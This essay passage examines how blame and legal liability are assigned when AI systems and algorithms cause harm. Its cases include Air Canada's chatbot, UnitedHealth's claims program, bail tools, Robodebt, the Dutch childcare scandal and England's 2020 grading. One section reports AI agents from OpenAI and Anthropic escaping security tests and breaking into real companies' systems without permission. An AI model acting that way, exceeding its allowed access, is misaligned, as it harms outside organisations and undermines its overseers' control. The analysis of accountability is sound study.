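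However, setting a goal protects a principal from blame less when the agent is a machine than when it is a person. The third study swapped the roles of the AI and the human. When an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack, participants rated the person's blame at 94 and the AI's at only about 25. A human who gave a machine the same harmless instruction was rated at 50. Participants also blamed a machine less than a human for the same criminal choice (74 versus 94).

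The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company found in testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, it skipped the tests. Participants held the developer causally responsible in both versions. They rated it about as responsible as the user who ordered the hack in one version, and about as responsible as the AI that chose to hack in the other. Mentioning the developer hardly affected ratings of the AI but lowered those of the user, especially when the user had only asked for money. The AI's involvement therefore did little to protect the developer from blame. However, participants knew exactly what the developer had done wrong, which a real victim may take years to find out.

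In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user who had asked only for money received 28 points of blame, down from 50, for the same behavior. Many companies build agents from several suppliers' components, and describing those systems accurately could make whoever set the goal look less responsible. However, the users in these stories were private individuals, and people may expect a company to know more about what it has bought.

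### Air Canada's chatbot

Companies have also argued in court that the machine, rather than the company, should be held responsible for a mistake. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights for about CA$1,640 and applied for the discount in time. Air Canada refused because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel.

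In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

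Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. In effect, this blamed the victim for not clicking the link. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a company's website against another. A German court rejected a similar defence in June 2026. Google argued that users could check its AI search summaries for themselves, but the court held the company liable for the summaries' content (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

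The tribunal easily identified Air Canada as the responsible party, but the sanction was small. The airline had to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages, 15 months after the flights, and a small-claims ruling does not bind other courts. Few customers would spend that long pursuing so little, so an airline that wrongly refused a thousand such refunds might pay only one or two of them.

Moffatt's complaint may have changed more than the ruling did. A year before the ruling, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt had also kept a screenshot, which made the mistake easy to prove. Customers who phone an employee rarely have such a good record.

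### UnitedHealth's claims algorithm

Harm is harder to prove when a company uses the software internally. In 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, a large American health insurer, alleging that it used a program called nH Predict instead of doctors to decide when to stop paying for care after a hospital stay. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance funded by the US government, mainly for older people.

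The lawsuit followed an investigation by STAT, a health news site. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the program predicted. If so, the staff were formally allowed to disagree with the software but had good reason not to, like the recruiting director who had to defend overruling a recommendation. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum, quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, calls the program a guide to the care a patient may need and says the lawsuit has no merit.

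The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The claims for breach of contract survived because UnitedHealth had told customers in its own documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The company's alleged use of AI is therefore the basis for these claims against it.

The dispute over evidence shows how much work it takes to trace a harm through a large organisation. The court refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the first stage to the named patients and to withhold documents from before July 2019, when the company began using the program. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation, which found that the insurer's rate of refusing such claims more than doubled after it adopted the program. This makes the company's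 earlier practices relevant, although it doesn't prove that the program caused the increase.

The order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on what it designed the program to do, how much money it expected to save, how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, and what its internal AI review board knew. The company does not have to hand over the program's source code, data or underlying medical guidelines. This makes sense if the aim is to judge the managers, because a memo about projected savings would probably reveal more about their intentions than the code would. But the company also told the court that thousands of employees had been involved in ending patients' coverage, a large-scale example of the problem of many hands.

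In August 2026, the two sides in the UnitedHealth case were still arguing about how to calculate damages. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) defends a method based on how much customers had overpaid for their insurance. If the court accepts that method, UnitedHealth could owe money to many customers, which would be a far larger sanction than repaying the cost of a few patients' care.

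The use of AI also seems to have added to public anger at insurers. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues report in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that insurers' use of AI has caused controversy and drawn lawmakers' attention, after many reports of wrongful refusals. They also note that delays and wrongful refusals were problems long before AI, so it is hard to say how angry people would have been if human clerks had made the same decisions. In YouGov's poll of 1,181 insured Americans, *Are Americans ready to trust AI with their health insurance*, most still wanted a human involved in deciding claims.

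Experiments on hospitals give better evidence that AI can increase blame. In two studies, Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues at the University of Cambridge found that people were more likely to hold a hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action after a medical error involving AI than after one involving only a doctor. The reaction was weaker if the doctor had worked actively with the AI instead of just relying on it. This is the reverse of the outrage deficit in hiring. Patients may see reliance on AI as a sign that the hospital didn't care enough to give them a doctor's attention, and they may judge an insurer that promised them a physician the same way.

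### The intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether OpenAI's data was safe. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), an internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that the agents were its own and had escaped from a security test. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

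The announcement prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations without permission. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that two of the three had not noticed. The earliest incidents dated from April.

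Outsiders depended heavily on the developers to learn of these harms and trace them. Hugging Face detected its intruder but could not identify it, and two of Anthropic's victims would probably not have known about the harm unless the company had searched its records and told them. The agents left a trail of evidence, as Köbis and colleagues had suggested machines might, but it belonged to the companies that had caused the harm.

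The press and the companies described responsibility differently. NPR ran the headline *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* and reported that OpenAI called two of its models responsible. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a more direct statement from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models." OpenAI later admitted in its technical report that early signals could have led to a faster response.

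Anthropic spread the responsibility more widely. Good Morning America reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. This was untrue because of what the company called a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm running the tests. But Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in line with what engineers call a blameless postmortem, a review that looks for causes without punishing individuals so that staff will speak openly about mistakes. Such a review can be a good way to learn, but it is not accountability in Bovens's sense, because the company questions itself and decides the consequences.

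People had made the most important choices. Anthropic had deliberately switched off its models' usual safeguards for the tests, and said those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Anyone who runs a hacking test without such safeguards has a clear duty to isolate the test. Talk of models going rogue draws attention away from that duty, much as it did for the juror who gave GenAIZ 65% of the fault.

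The companies' responses were mostly voluntary. OpenAI pledged to support a joint investigation and published its technical report in August. Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a deeper analysis of the incidents, including another that the UK AI Security Institute had reported from its own tests. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). He also said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent". It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its report to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

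Delangue's reaction fits the path model, in which blame depends heavily on intent. A human hacker who had done the same would have been very unlikely to get a joint statement. The quick disclosure probably also helped. Rewarding disclosure has some public benefit, because companies that expected severe punishment for what they found in their own records might look less carefully.

### Rules that keep liability on people and firms

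The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new regulations to make AI safe, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). That can work only if courts can hold somebody liable. *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises the existing routes. Courts can ask whether a company authorised its agent to act, as they would with a human representative. They can also treat the agent as a defective product, as Florida's attorney general has done in a lawsuit against OpenAI. Companies and their suppliers can agree by contract who will bear the cost, but such contracts do not bind injured consumers.

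California has removed the defence that Air Canada tried. Its law AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault, including the victim. AB 316 therefore stops defendants from blaming the AI but doesn't decide who takes the blame it would have received. Jurors under AB 316 are in the same position as the mock jurors in phase two, when the leakage happened.

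Colorado's rule deals with the division of fault directly but covers fewer cases. A May 2026 law replaces the state's earlier AI Act and takes effect in January 2027. It applies to lawsuits under state anti-discrimination law over important decisions that an automated system has influenced. According to Nguyen and colleagues, courts will divide fault between the system's developer and its deployer according to how much each was to blame. Neither an employer nor its software supplier could avoid its share of fault by blaming the other. The rule would not help someone whose files an agent had deleted, because that isn't discrimination.

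The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale from 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, so victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any one of them, which is the rule Nguyen and colleagues want for the United States.

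However, the directive protects only individuals, and only against death, injury and damage to property or personal data. It wouldn't have covered Moffatt's overpriced tickets, a rejected job application or the intrusion at Hugging Face. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled part of this gap. It would have helped people who sue over carelessness by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whose losses fall outside the product rules must rely on each country's own law, often without access to the company's records, which can matter a lot, as the fight over UnitedHealth's documents suggests.

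### Remaining gaps and the case against strict liability

Critics think American law still gives AI companies too many ways to avoid liability. Weil (2026) calls for three changes that would make these companies liable for what their systems do, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) thinks the gaps are especially serious in the case of companies that develop the underlying models. Several contracts may separate a developer from the victim, and the developer can say that it did not choose how its customers would use the model.

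In an interview for *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center says that when an agent distributes a task among thousands of other agents, nobody can easily reconstruct who decided what. Weinstock and two colleagues suggest borrowing from medieval English law on dogs to classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether an owner can answer for them. They compare a city's chatbot to a Pomeranian, whose owner pays for the occasional bite, and an AI system that ranks emergency patients to a pit bull, which needs closer regulation. The hardest cases are the systems they compare to wolves, which are dangerous and have no owner.

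Farrar presents the Hugging Face intrusion as one version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI's agents had an owner, which identified itself within about two weeks of the start of the main attack. The comparison would fit better if the agents had been earning their own money and running on computers that nobody could trace to a company. When agents have a known owner, the number of steps in the chain need not matter so much, because a rule that makes the deployer pay for any harm its agents cause would spare the court from finding out which of a thousand agents made the mistake.

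Strict liability could burden small developers and slow innovation. Nguyen and colleagues concede this even of their narrower proposal, which applies only to careless companies. A large firm can insure itself or absorb an occasional large payment, but a small one may have to leave the market. Strict liability could therefore leave a few big companies in control of AI, and they may be harder to hold accountable in other ways.

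Strict liability could also discourage useful products. An AI medical assistant might earn its maker $800,000 a year and give patients benefits worth $5 million, but cause $1 million of harm despite every reasonable precaution. If the maker is liable only for carelessness, it pays nothing for the harm and keeps selling the product. Under strict liability, it loses $200,000 and withdraws the product, leaving patients worse off. The maker could raise its price, but hospitals may not pay for benefits that go mostly to patients. The argument is weaker for products whose benefits go mainly to the company, such as an agent that replaces its customer service staff. If the company's gains from such a product don't cover the harm it causes, the company probably shouldn't be using it.

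Supporters of strict liability can reply that liability for carelessness works only if victims can prove it. A patient who sues an insurer has to learn what its managers knew, and the insurer holds the documents. Strict liability removes that step, though proving a defect in a complex AI system may be nearly as hard. In a 1944 California case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, Justice Roger Traynor argued that manufacturers can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. This is a good argument for compensating victims, but a weaker one for deterrence unless premiums depend on a company's safety record.

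Companies can still try to shift blame to the victim under strict liability. The EU directive lets courts reduce compensation when the victim's fault contributed to the damage. A company that can no longer defend itself by blaming its machine or arguing that it was careful will have more reason to argue that the customer should have made a backup, read the warning or clicked on the link.

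## Algorithms in courts and welfare offices

When governments lose in court, taxpayers fund the compensation. Ministers and elected judges personally risk mainly their positions, so public blame matters more to them than damages. Critics worry that algorithms protect them from that blame. An official who follows an algorithm's advice can point to it when things go wrong, but has to explain any decision to reject good advice.

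### Judges who follow or reject advice

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested how advice from an algorithm affects the blame placed on a judge. Participants read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drives drunk and kills a pedestrian. In one version, the judge decided alone. In the other six, the judge had advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both. The advice was either probation, which the judge followed, or prison, which the judge rejected.

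The first experiment combined two samples that matched the US population, 923 people from an online service and 1,842 from a University of Chicago panel. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that people would blame the judge less for following the algorithm and more for rejecting it. Instead, blame rose slightly in both cases, by 9 points out of 100 when the judge followed the algorithm and about 6 when the judge rejected it. Participants also blamed the algorithm for its bad advice, but this did not reduce how much they blamed the judge. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect, and nothing in the story changed how likely people were to vote for the judge.

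A second experiment, with 1,423 people, left out the probation officer. Blame shifted in the same direction but by less, and the differences were no longer statistically significant. The safest reading is that advice had little effect on blame, not that following an algorithm increases it.

Participants in the second experiment also said whose judgment the decision had reflected and whose it should have reflected. Those who thought the judge should have relied less on the algorithm blamed the judge more. One explained that judges "hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this belief accounts for about two thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm. But that share is less than 2 points out of 100, and participants who already blamed the judge may have been more likely to say that the judge should have relied less on the algorithm.

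Trust in experts mattered more. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, the participants who trusted experts most gave the judge about a third more blame than those who trusted experts least. A judge who wants to avoid criticism would therefore need to know how much the audience trusts experts.

These results seem to conflict with the MIT study in which advice from an AI system reduced a biased decision-maker's responsibility. The stories in that study suggested racial bias, which could have come from the advice, whereas Ozer and colleagues described a failed prediction about one dangerous driver. Ozer and colleagues also tested only one kind of mistake. Nobody can find out whether an imprisoned defendant would have driven drunk again, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when an algorithm helps to imprison somebody harmless.

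Other evidence suggests that using AI does sometimes shield governments from blame. In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information on citizens’ blame*, Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) surveyed 1,098 Chinese citizens, who blamed the authorities less for administrative errors when AI had made or helped make the decision. Dutch participants, by contrast, held public bodies just as responsible for an algorithm's discrimination as for an official's. The Chinese study concerned government authorities rather than a judge with a personal duty to decide. Citizens of a one-party state may also expect different things of government or be more careful about criticising it. It would be premature to treat the American result as a general rule.

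### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Judges' behaviour suggests that they expect more protection than Ozer and colleagues found. When police in Kentucky arrest somebody, a judge decides, usually in a phone call of a few minutes, whether the person must post money to leave jail before trial. Since 1976 the state has used a checklist to predict who will miss court or commit another crime. The version introduced in March 2011 scored defendants from 0 to 24. For example, another pending case added seven points, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two. The judge heard only whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24).

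In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk, and it did not change how the checklist worked. Judges could still require money bail if they gave a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares about 131,000 cases from before and after the law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction.

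Before the law, 90% of defendants had low or moderate scores, but judges released only 32% of them without money bail. Afterwards, lenient decisions for these defendants rose by about half compared with those for high-risk defendants. The predictions may explain some of that rise, because the law also required the phone call to include the risk level, which judges had previously used in only about 80% of cases. Allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for people just below the high-risk cut-off.

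If judges already knew the risk level, the recommendation gave them no new information about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that it reduced the consequences they would face for a mistake. Judges may make the news for releasing somebody dangerous, but they are rarely criticized for setting bail too high, since nobody can know what the defendant would have done. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a Kentucky man who spent 83 days in jail in 2018 because he could not pay $7,500.

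In Albright's model, a judge demands money when

chance of misconduct × cost of blame for releasing > chance of detention × cost of detaining

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of reoffending or missing court, and the judge rates being blamed for it as a harm of 30. The expected harm from blame is 0.2 × 30 = 6. If demanding money has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge rates as a harm of 10, the expected harm from jailing is 0.5 × 10 = 5. Because 6 is greater than 5, the judge demands money. If the recommendation reduces the harm of being blamed from 30 to 20, the expected harm from blame falls to 4, and the judge releases the same defendant.

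The Kentucky data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature, or because agreeing was quicker than giving a reason. Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. In New York, judges routinely said that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. The judges' protection from blame in Kentucky also came from people. Albright told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature."

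Judges' behavior before elections also suggests that they think about blame when they handle these recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct rates hardly changed. Perhaps the judges wanted to be able to say they had followed the advice, or they just wanted to look tough and would have detained more people even without it.

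Officials can act for years on the mistaken belief that an algorithm will protect them from public blame. A released defendant rarely does something terrible enough to make the news, so most judges never find out whether voters would accept the algorithm as an excuse. Judges may also care less about the average voter than about a newspaper, an opponent or a disciplinary body, any of which could use an ignored warning against them. A mistaken belief about blame can change officials' decisions as much as a correct one. In Kentucky, believing that the algorithm offered protection may have been a good thing, because fear of blame had pushed judges towards jailing people whom the state's checklist rated as fairly safe. The same belief could make a welfare official less careful about cutting off a family's benefits.

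### Named administrators and distrust of other algorithms

Ministers are further from individual decisions than judges are, and someone else usually runs the programme. Bertelli and Van Ryzin tested whether this helps politicians in *Heuristics and political accountability in complex governance* (2020), using stories about US government business loans and food inspections. Learning of a programme's failure generally made their 1,105 participants less willing to vote for the incumbent. When the story identified an administrator responsible for the programme, participants tended to shift blame from the politician to the administrator and became more willing to vote for the politician.

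The opposite also seems to hold. In the English street-maintenance experiment, James and colleagues found that people blamed politicians more after reading that the politicians managed the service than after reading nothing about who managed it. Neither study involved an algorithm, but they suggest that a minister in trouble over a computer system would gain more by naming the official in charge of it than by blaming the computer.

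Algorithmic failures also affect how people see unrelated government programmes. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. One used the true story of Tammy Dobbs, a disabled woman in Arkansas whose state-funded care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after an algorithm reassessed her. Some participants read this version, while others read that a person had reassessed her. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make similar mistakes in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 among those who read about the algorithm and 4.84 among those who read about the person.

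Longoni and colleagues think that this happens because people see algorithms as much alike. When participants read that different states' algorithms came from different contractors and had little in common, they no longer judged the second algorithm more harshly than a second person. However, an algorithm and a person are not quite comparable here, because one program can decide every case in a state, whereas one bad employee handles only some. Expecting an algorithm's problem to be widespread may therefore be sensible.

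Distrust on this scale could put pressure on governments to check their systems, but it can also hurt the people those systems are supposed to help. In another study, 201 parents and expectant parents read about errors in cash assistance for poor families in Michigan. They were less willing to apply for the same benefit in their own state if an algorithm had made the errors and their state used one too. A government saves money when people don't apply, so losing applicants does little to penalize it.

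Putting a person in charge of the second algorithm removed the extra distrust. Participants rated the risk of error at 5.39 for an algorithm alone, 4.60 for a person alone and 4.30 for a person who made the final decision after an algorithm did a first calculation. Participants were not told whether this person would have the time or information to correct the algorithm. A government could therefore regain trust by appointing a reviewer with little real control, and that reviewer could easily become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the next failure.

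### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt, as Australians called it, was an income-matching program, not AI. It compared the yearly income that employers reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income people had declared while claiming benefits. If the two did not match and the person couldn't explain why, the program spread the yearly figure evenly across 26 fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual earnings.

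This goes badly wrong for anyone with irregular work. Take an invented example of a woman who earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims A$500 a fortnight for the second half. Averaging gives

26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

If the benefit stops at an income of A$900, the program calculates that she was never entitled to it and issues a debt notice for 13 × 500 = A$6,500, although she declared everything correctly. To dispute the debt, she needs payslips that may be several years old. Officials had long known about this problem with averaging and had previously checked cases by hand. Automation let the department send about 20,000 notices a week, roughly as many as it had once handled in a year.

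The government tried the method in 2015 and expanded it in 2016. The harm was public by January 2017, when people were sharing their letters online and newspapers were reporting them. The national ombudsman and a Senate committee soon began inquiries, but the public still did not know that the scheme was unlawful. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averaging. From March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled the same way in several individual cases. The department accepted the rulings without appealing, and because rulings at that level were private, other claimants could not use them.

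Ministers at first blamed the people who received the letters. Alan Tudge, then the minister for human services, warned on television in December 2016 that people who owed money might end up in prison. The government conceded that the debts were unlawful only in November 2019, when it faced a Federal Court case brought with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. By then it had wrongly taken money from around 400,000 people, according to SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog*. SBS also reports that the scheme has been linked to multiple suicides, including that of Jarred Madgwick, who died within hours of receiving notice of an A$2,000 debt.

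In the first robodebt class action, the state agreed to return A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation's timeline of the case. Evidence from a later public inquiry led the claimants to reopen the settlement, and the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share this amount, an average of A$3,800 each. Some of them will have waited ten years for these payments, which should start before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

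Individual decision-makers have lost much less. Scott Morrison had started the scheme as social services minister, and he won the May 2019 election as prime minister after more than two years of public complaints about it. His coalition lost in 2022, but voters were also concerned about the pandemic, climate change and the cost of living, so the result doesn't show how much Robodebt hurt him. The Labor Party won that election after promising a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, and set one up three months after taking office. In its 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Kathryn Campbell, who had run the department responsible, resigned from a later government post within weeks of the report.

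The royal commission referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate them. The NACC reversed that decision after a watchdog criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest. On 11 March 2026, in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026), it announced that two of the six, former senior officials Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that Withnell intentionally misled officials in another department in 2015 while they were preparing a proposal for the cabinet.

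The commission cleared Morrison and attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. It also decided not to refer anyone for criminal charges, which one victim called "grossly disappointing" in Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

So the inquiries identified administrators, and the politician came off better, much as in the experiment by Bertelli and Van Ryzin. That may be the right result if the officials did deceive him. Still, a minister who launches a scheme to recover large sums from poor people has a duty to ask whether it is legal, and under the path model of blame, ignorance is a weak excuse for somebody who could easily have asked. Announcing the second settlement in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, the new government's attorney-general,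 Rowland, blamed "the heartless and disastrous policies of the former Liberal government" and, like the other leaders, put little blame on the computer.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case did involve a learning algorithm, although people did much of the damage. The tax authority pays working parents a large part of their childcare costs in advance and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it scored new applications with a risk model trained on earlier ones. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores without knowing why they had scored high. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

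Other families came under suspicion because human investigators had decided that their childcare agency was fraudulent. The authority treated small errors very harshly, no matter how it had identified a family. A parent who could not prove having paid a few hundred euros of their share might have to return a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. A fairer algorithm would have changed which families got into trouble without making the consequences less severe.

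Parents knew at once that the state was demanding money, and many assumed they had done something wrong. It took far longer for anyone to see a pattern. One of the first was Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran a childcare agency in Eindhoven whose customers lost their benefits in 2014. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of these families in 2017. The same year an in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advised the authority that it had acted unlawfully and should compensate them, but her superiors set the advice aside and parliament did not learn of it until 2020. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws published what they found. Some parents who asked for their own files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

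The political consequences were much greater than in Australia. The junior finance minister responsible, Menno Snel, resigned in December 2019. A year later a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts for what it called an unprecedented injustice. Several former ministers had told the committee that their officials hadn't properly informed them. In January 2021 Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, resigned as Labour Party leader, and Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned the next day.

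Elections were due two months later anyway, and Rutte's ministers stayed on as caretakers. Rutte's party won 34 seats, one more than before, and he became prime minister again. Leijten's Socialist Party had helped expose the scandal and had not been in government, yet it fell from 14 seats to 9. The pandemic dominated the campaign, and several of the large parties had been in government while the harm was happening, so voters who wanted to punish somebody had no obvious way to do it.

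Omtzigt left his party and founded a new one that promised better government, and voters rewarded him with 20 seats in 2023. He had left politics by the election of October 2025, when the party lost every seat. In 2024, Palmen, the lawyer whose advice had been unwelcome, became the junior minister in charge of compensating the families.

By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and was still working through their claims. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality, but this only moved money from one part of the state to another. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case against the tax authority, partly because Dutch law gives the state immunity. Parliament was a much more effective forum than the criminal courts, as Bovens's account of legal protection for state bodies would suggest.

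### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in England in March 2020, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled the summer exams. Teachers instead estimated the grade each student would have got and ranked the students in each subject. Teachers' estimates tend to be optimistic, so Williamson instructed Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep the overall spread of grades similar to previous years.

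Ofqual calculated the grades with a statistical formula, not with AI that learned as it went along. For each subject at a school, the formula started with the grades of the school's students over the previous three years and adjusted them if the current students had done better or worse in earlier exams. It then assigned the grades in order of the teachers' ranking. In a class of 20 at a school where 5% usually got the top grade, about one student could expect it. If nobody at the school had got it recently, even a brilliant student might miss out. Very small classes kept their teachers' estimates because the formula had too little data to work with. This helped private schools, which have more small classes.

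A-levels are the exams that decide most university places. When the results came out on 13 August, 39% of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Students could see this without help from lawyers or journalists, by comparing their grades with what they had expected and with the university offers they had lost. A committee of MPs had warned in July that the grading system might be unfair to disadvantaged students, and Scotland had abandoned a similar one two days before the English results. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, nevertheless called the grades robust. Students protested outside the education department, and on 17 August the government gave every student the teacher's estimate if it was higher.

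On 26 August Johnson tried to blame the formula, telling pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. But the formula had done roughly what Williamson had asked for, which was to stop grades from rising. Williamson said Ofqual had repeatedly assured him the system was sound. Ofqual's chair told MPs that the regulator would have preferred to hold exams with social distancing and that Williamson had decided to cancel them.

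Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned on 25 August, and the next day the government announced the removal of Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant in the education department. The arm's-length regulator drew blame away from the minister, as in Hood's agency strategy. Williamson kept his job for another year, until Johnson dismissed him in September 2021, and he was knighted six months later. In the May 2021 local elections, the Conservatives gained more than 200 council seats in England, helped by the popularity of the vaccination programme.

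Political feedback still worked quickly in one respect. The government abandoned the policy within four days and let teachers decide the grades again in 2021. Voters did not have to punish the minister at the ballot box, since a crowd of angry families a few days before the next set of results was apparently enough. The reversal raised the share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, and left popular universities with more students than places.

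### Failures that stay hidden

The public eventually blamed people in all three countries, but this took anywhere from days to years. The formula in England was no easier to understand than the averaging in Australia, but the English students were numerous, got their results on the same morning and had articulate parents and teachers on their side. Most people who received a Robodebt letter were poor, dealt with the department alone and had to prove that they had not cheated. The Dutch parents had all these disadvantages, and many also belonged to ethnic minorities. Who is harmed may affect the speed of the political response more than whether a machine was involved, although three cases are far too few to separate the two effects.

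These cases also all became public, so using them in the earlier deterrence calculation sets the chance that a harm becomes known to 100%. If only one in five serious failures becomes public, an official considering a risky system faces a fifth of the expected sanction that these cases suggest. Nobody knows the true proportion. Longoni and colleagues cite a count of more than 370 incidents linked to AI and algorithms that the press reported within three years, 140 of them in government, but this count can't include failures that no reporter heard about.

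In all three scandals, a letter or a grade alerted people that something had happened to them. The failures most likely to stay hidden probably come with no such notice. A program that wrongly ranks a family low on a housing list may make the family wait longer without ever sending a letter. Even in the Netherlands, parents who received demands for money could not have known that their nationality had raised their risk score, and this became public years later than the demands did. Hidden failures may also be smaller, or their victims may have had no lawyer with a personal reason to investigate.

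Exposed scandals also do not show how often the fear of exposure has stopped a minister from approving a bad system. Officials have some control over what becomes known. The Australian department, for example, kept the tribunal's rulings out of public view for more than two years by not appealing them.

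## Drone strikes and public support for force

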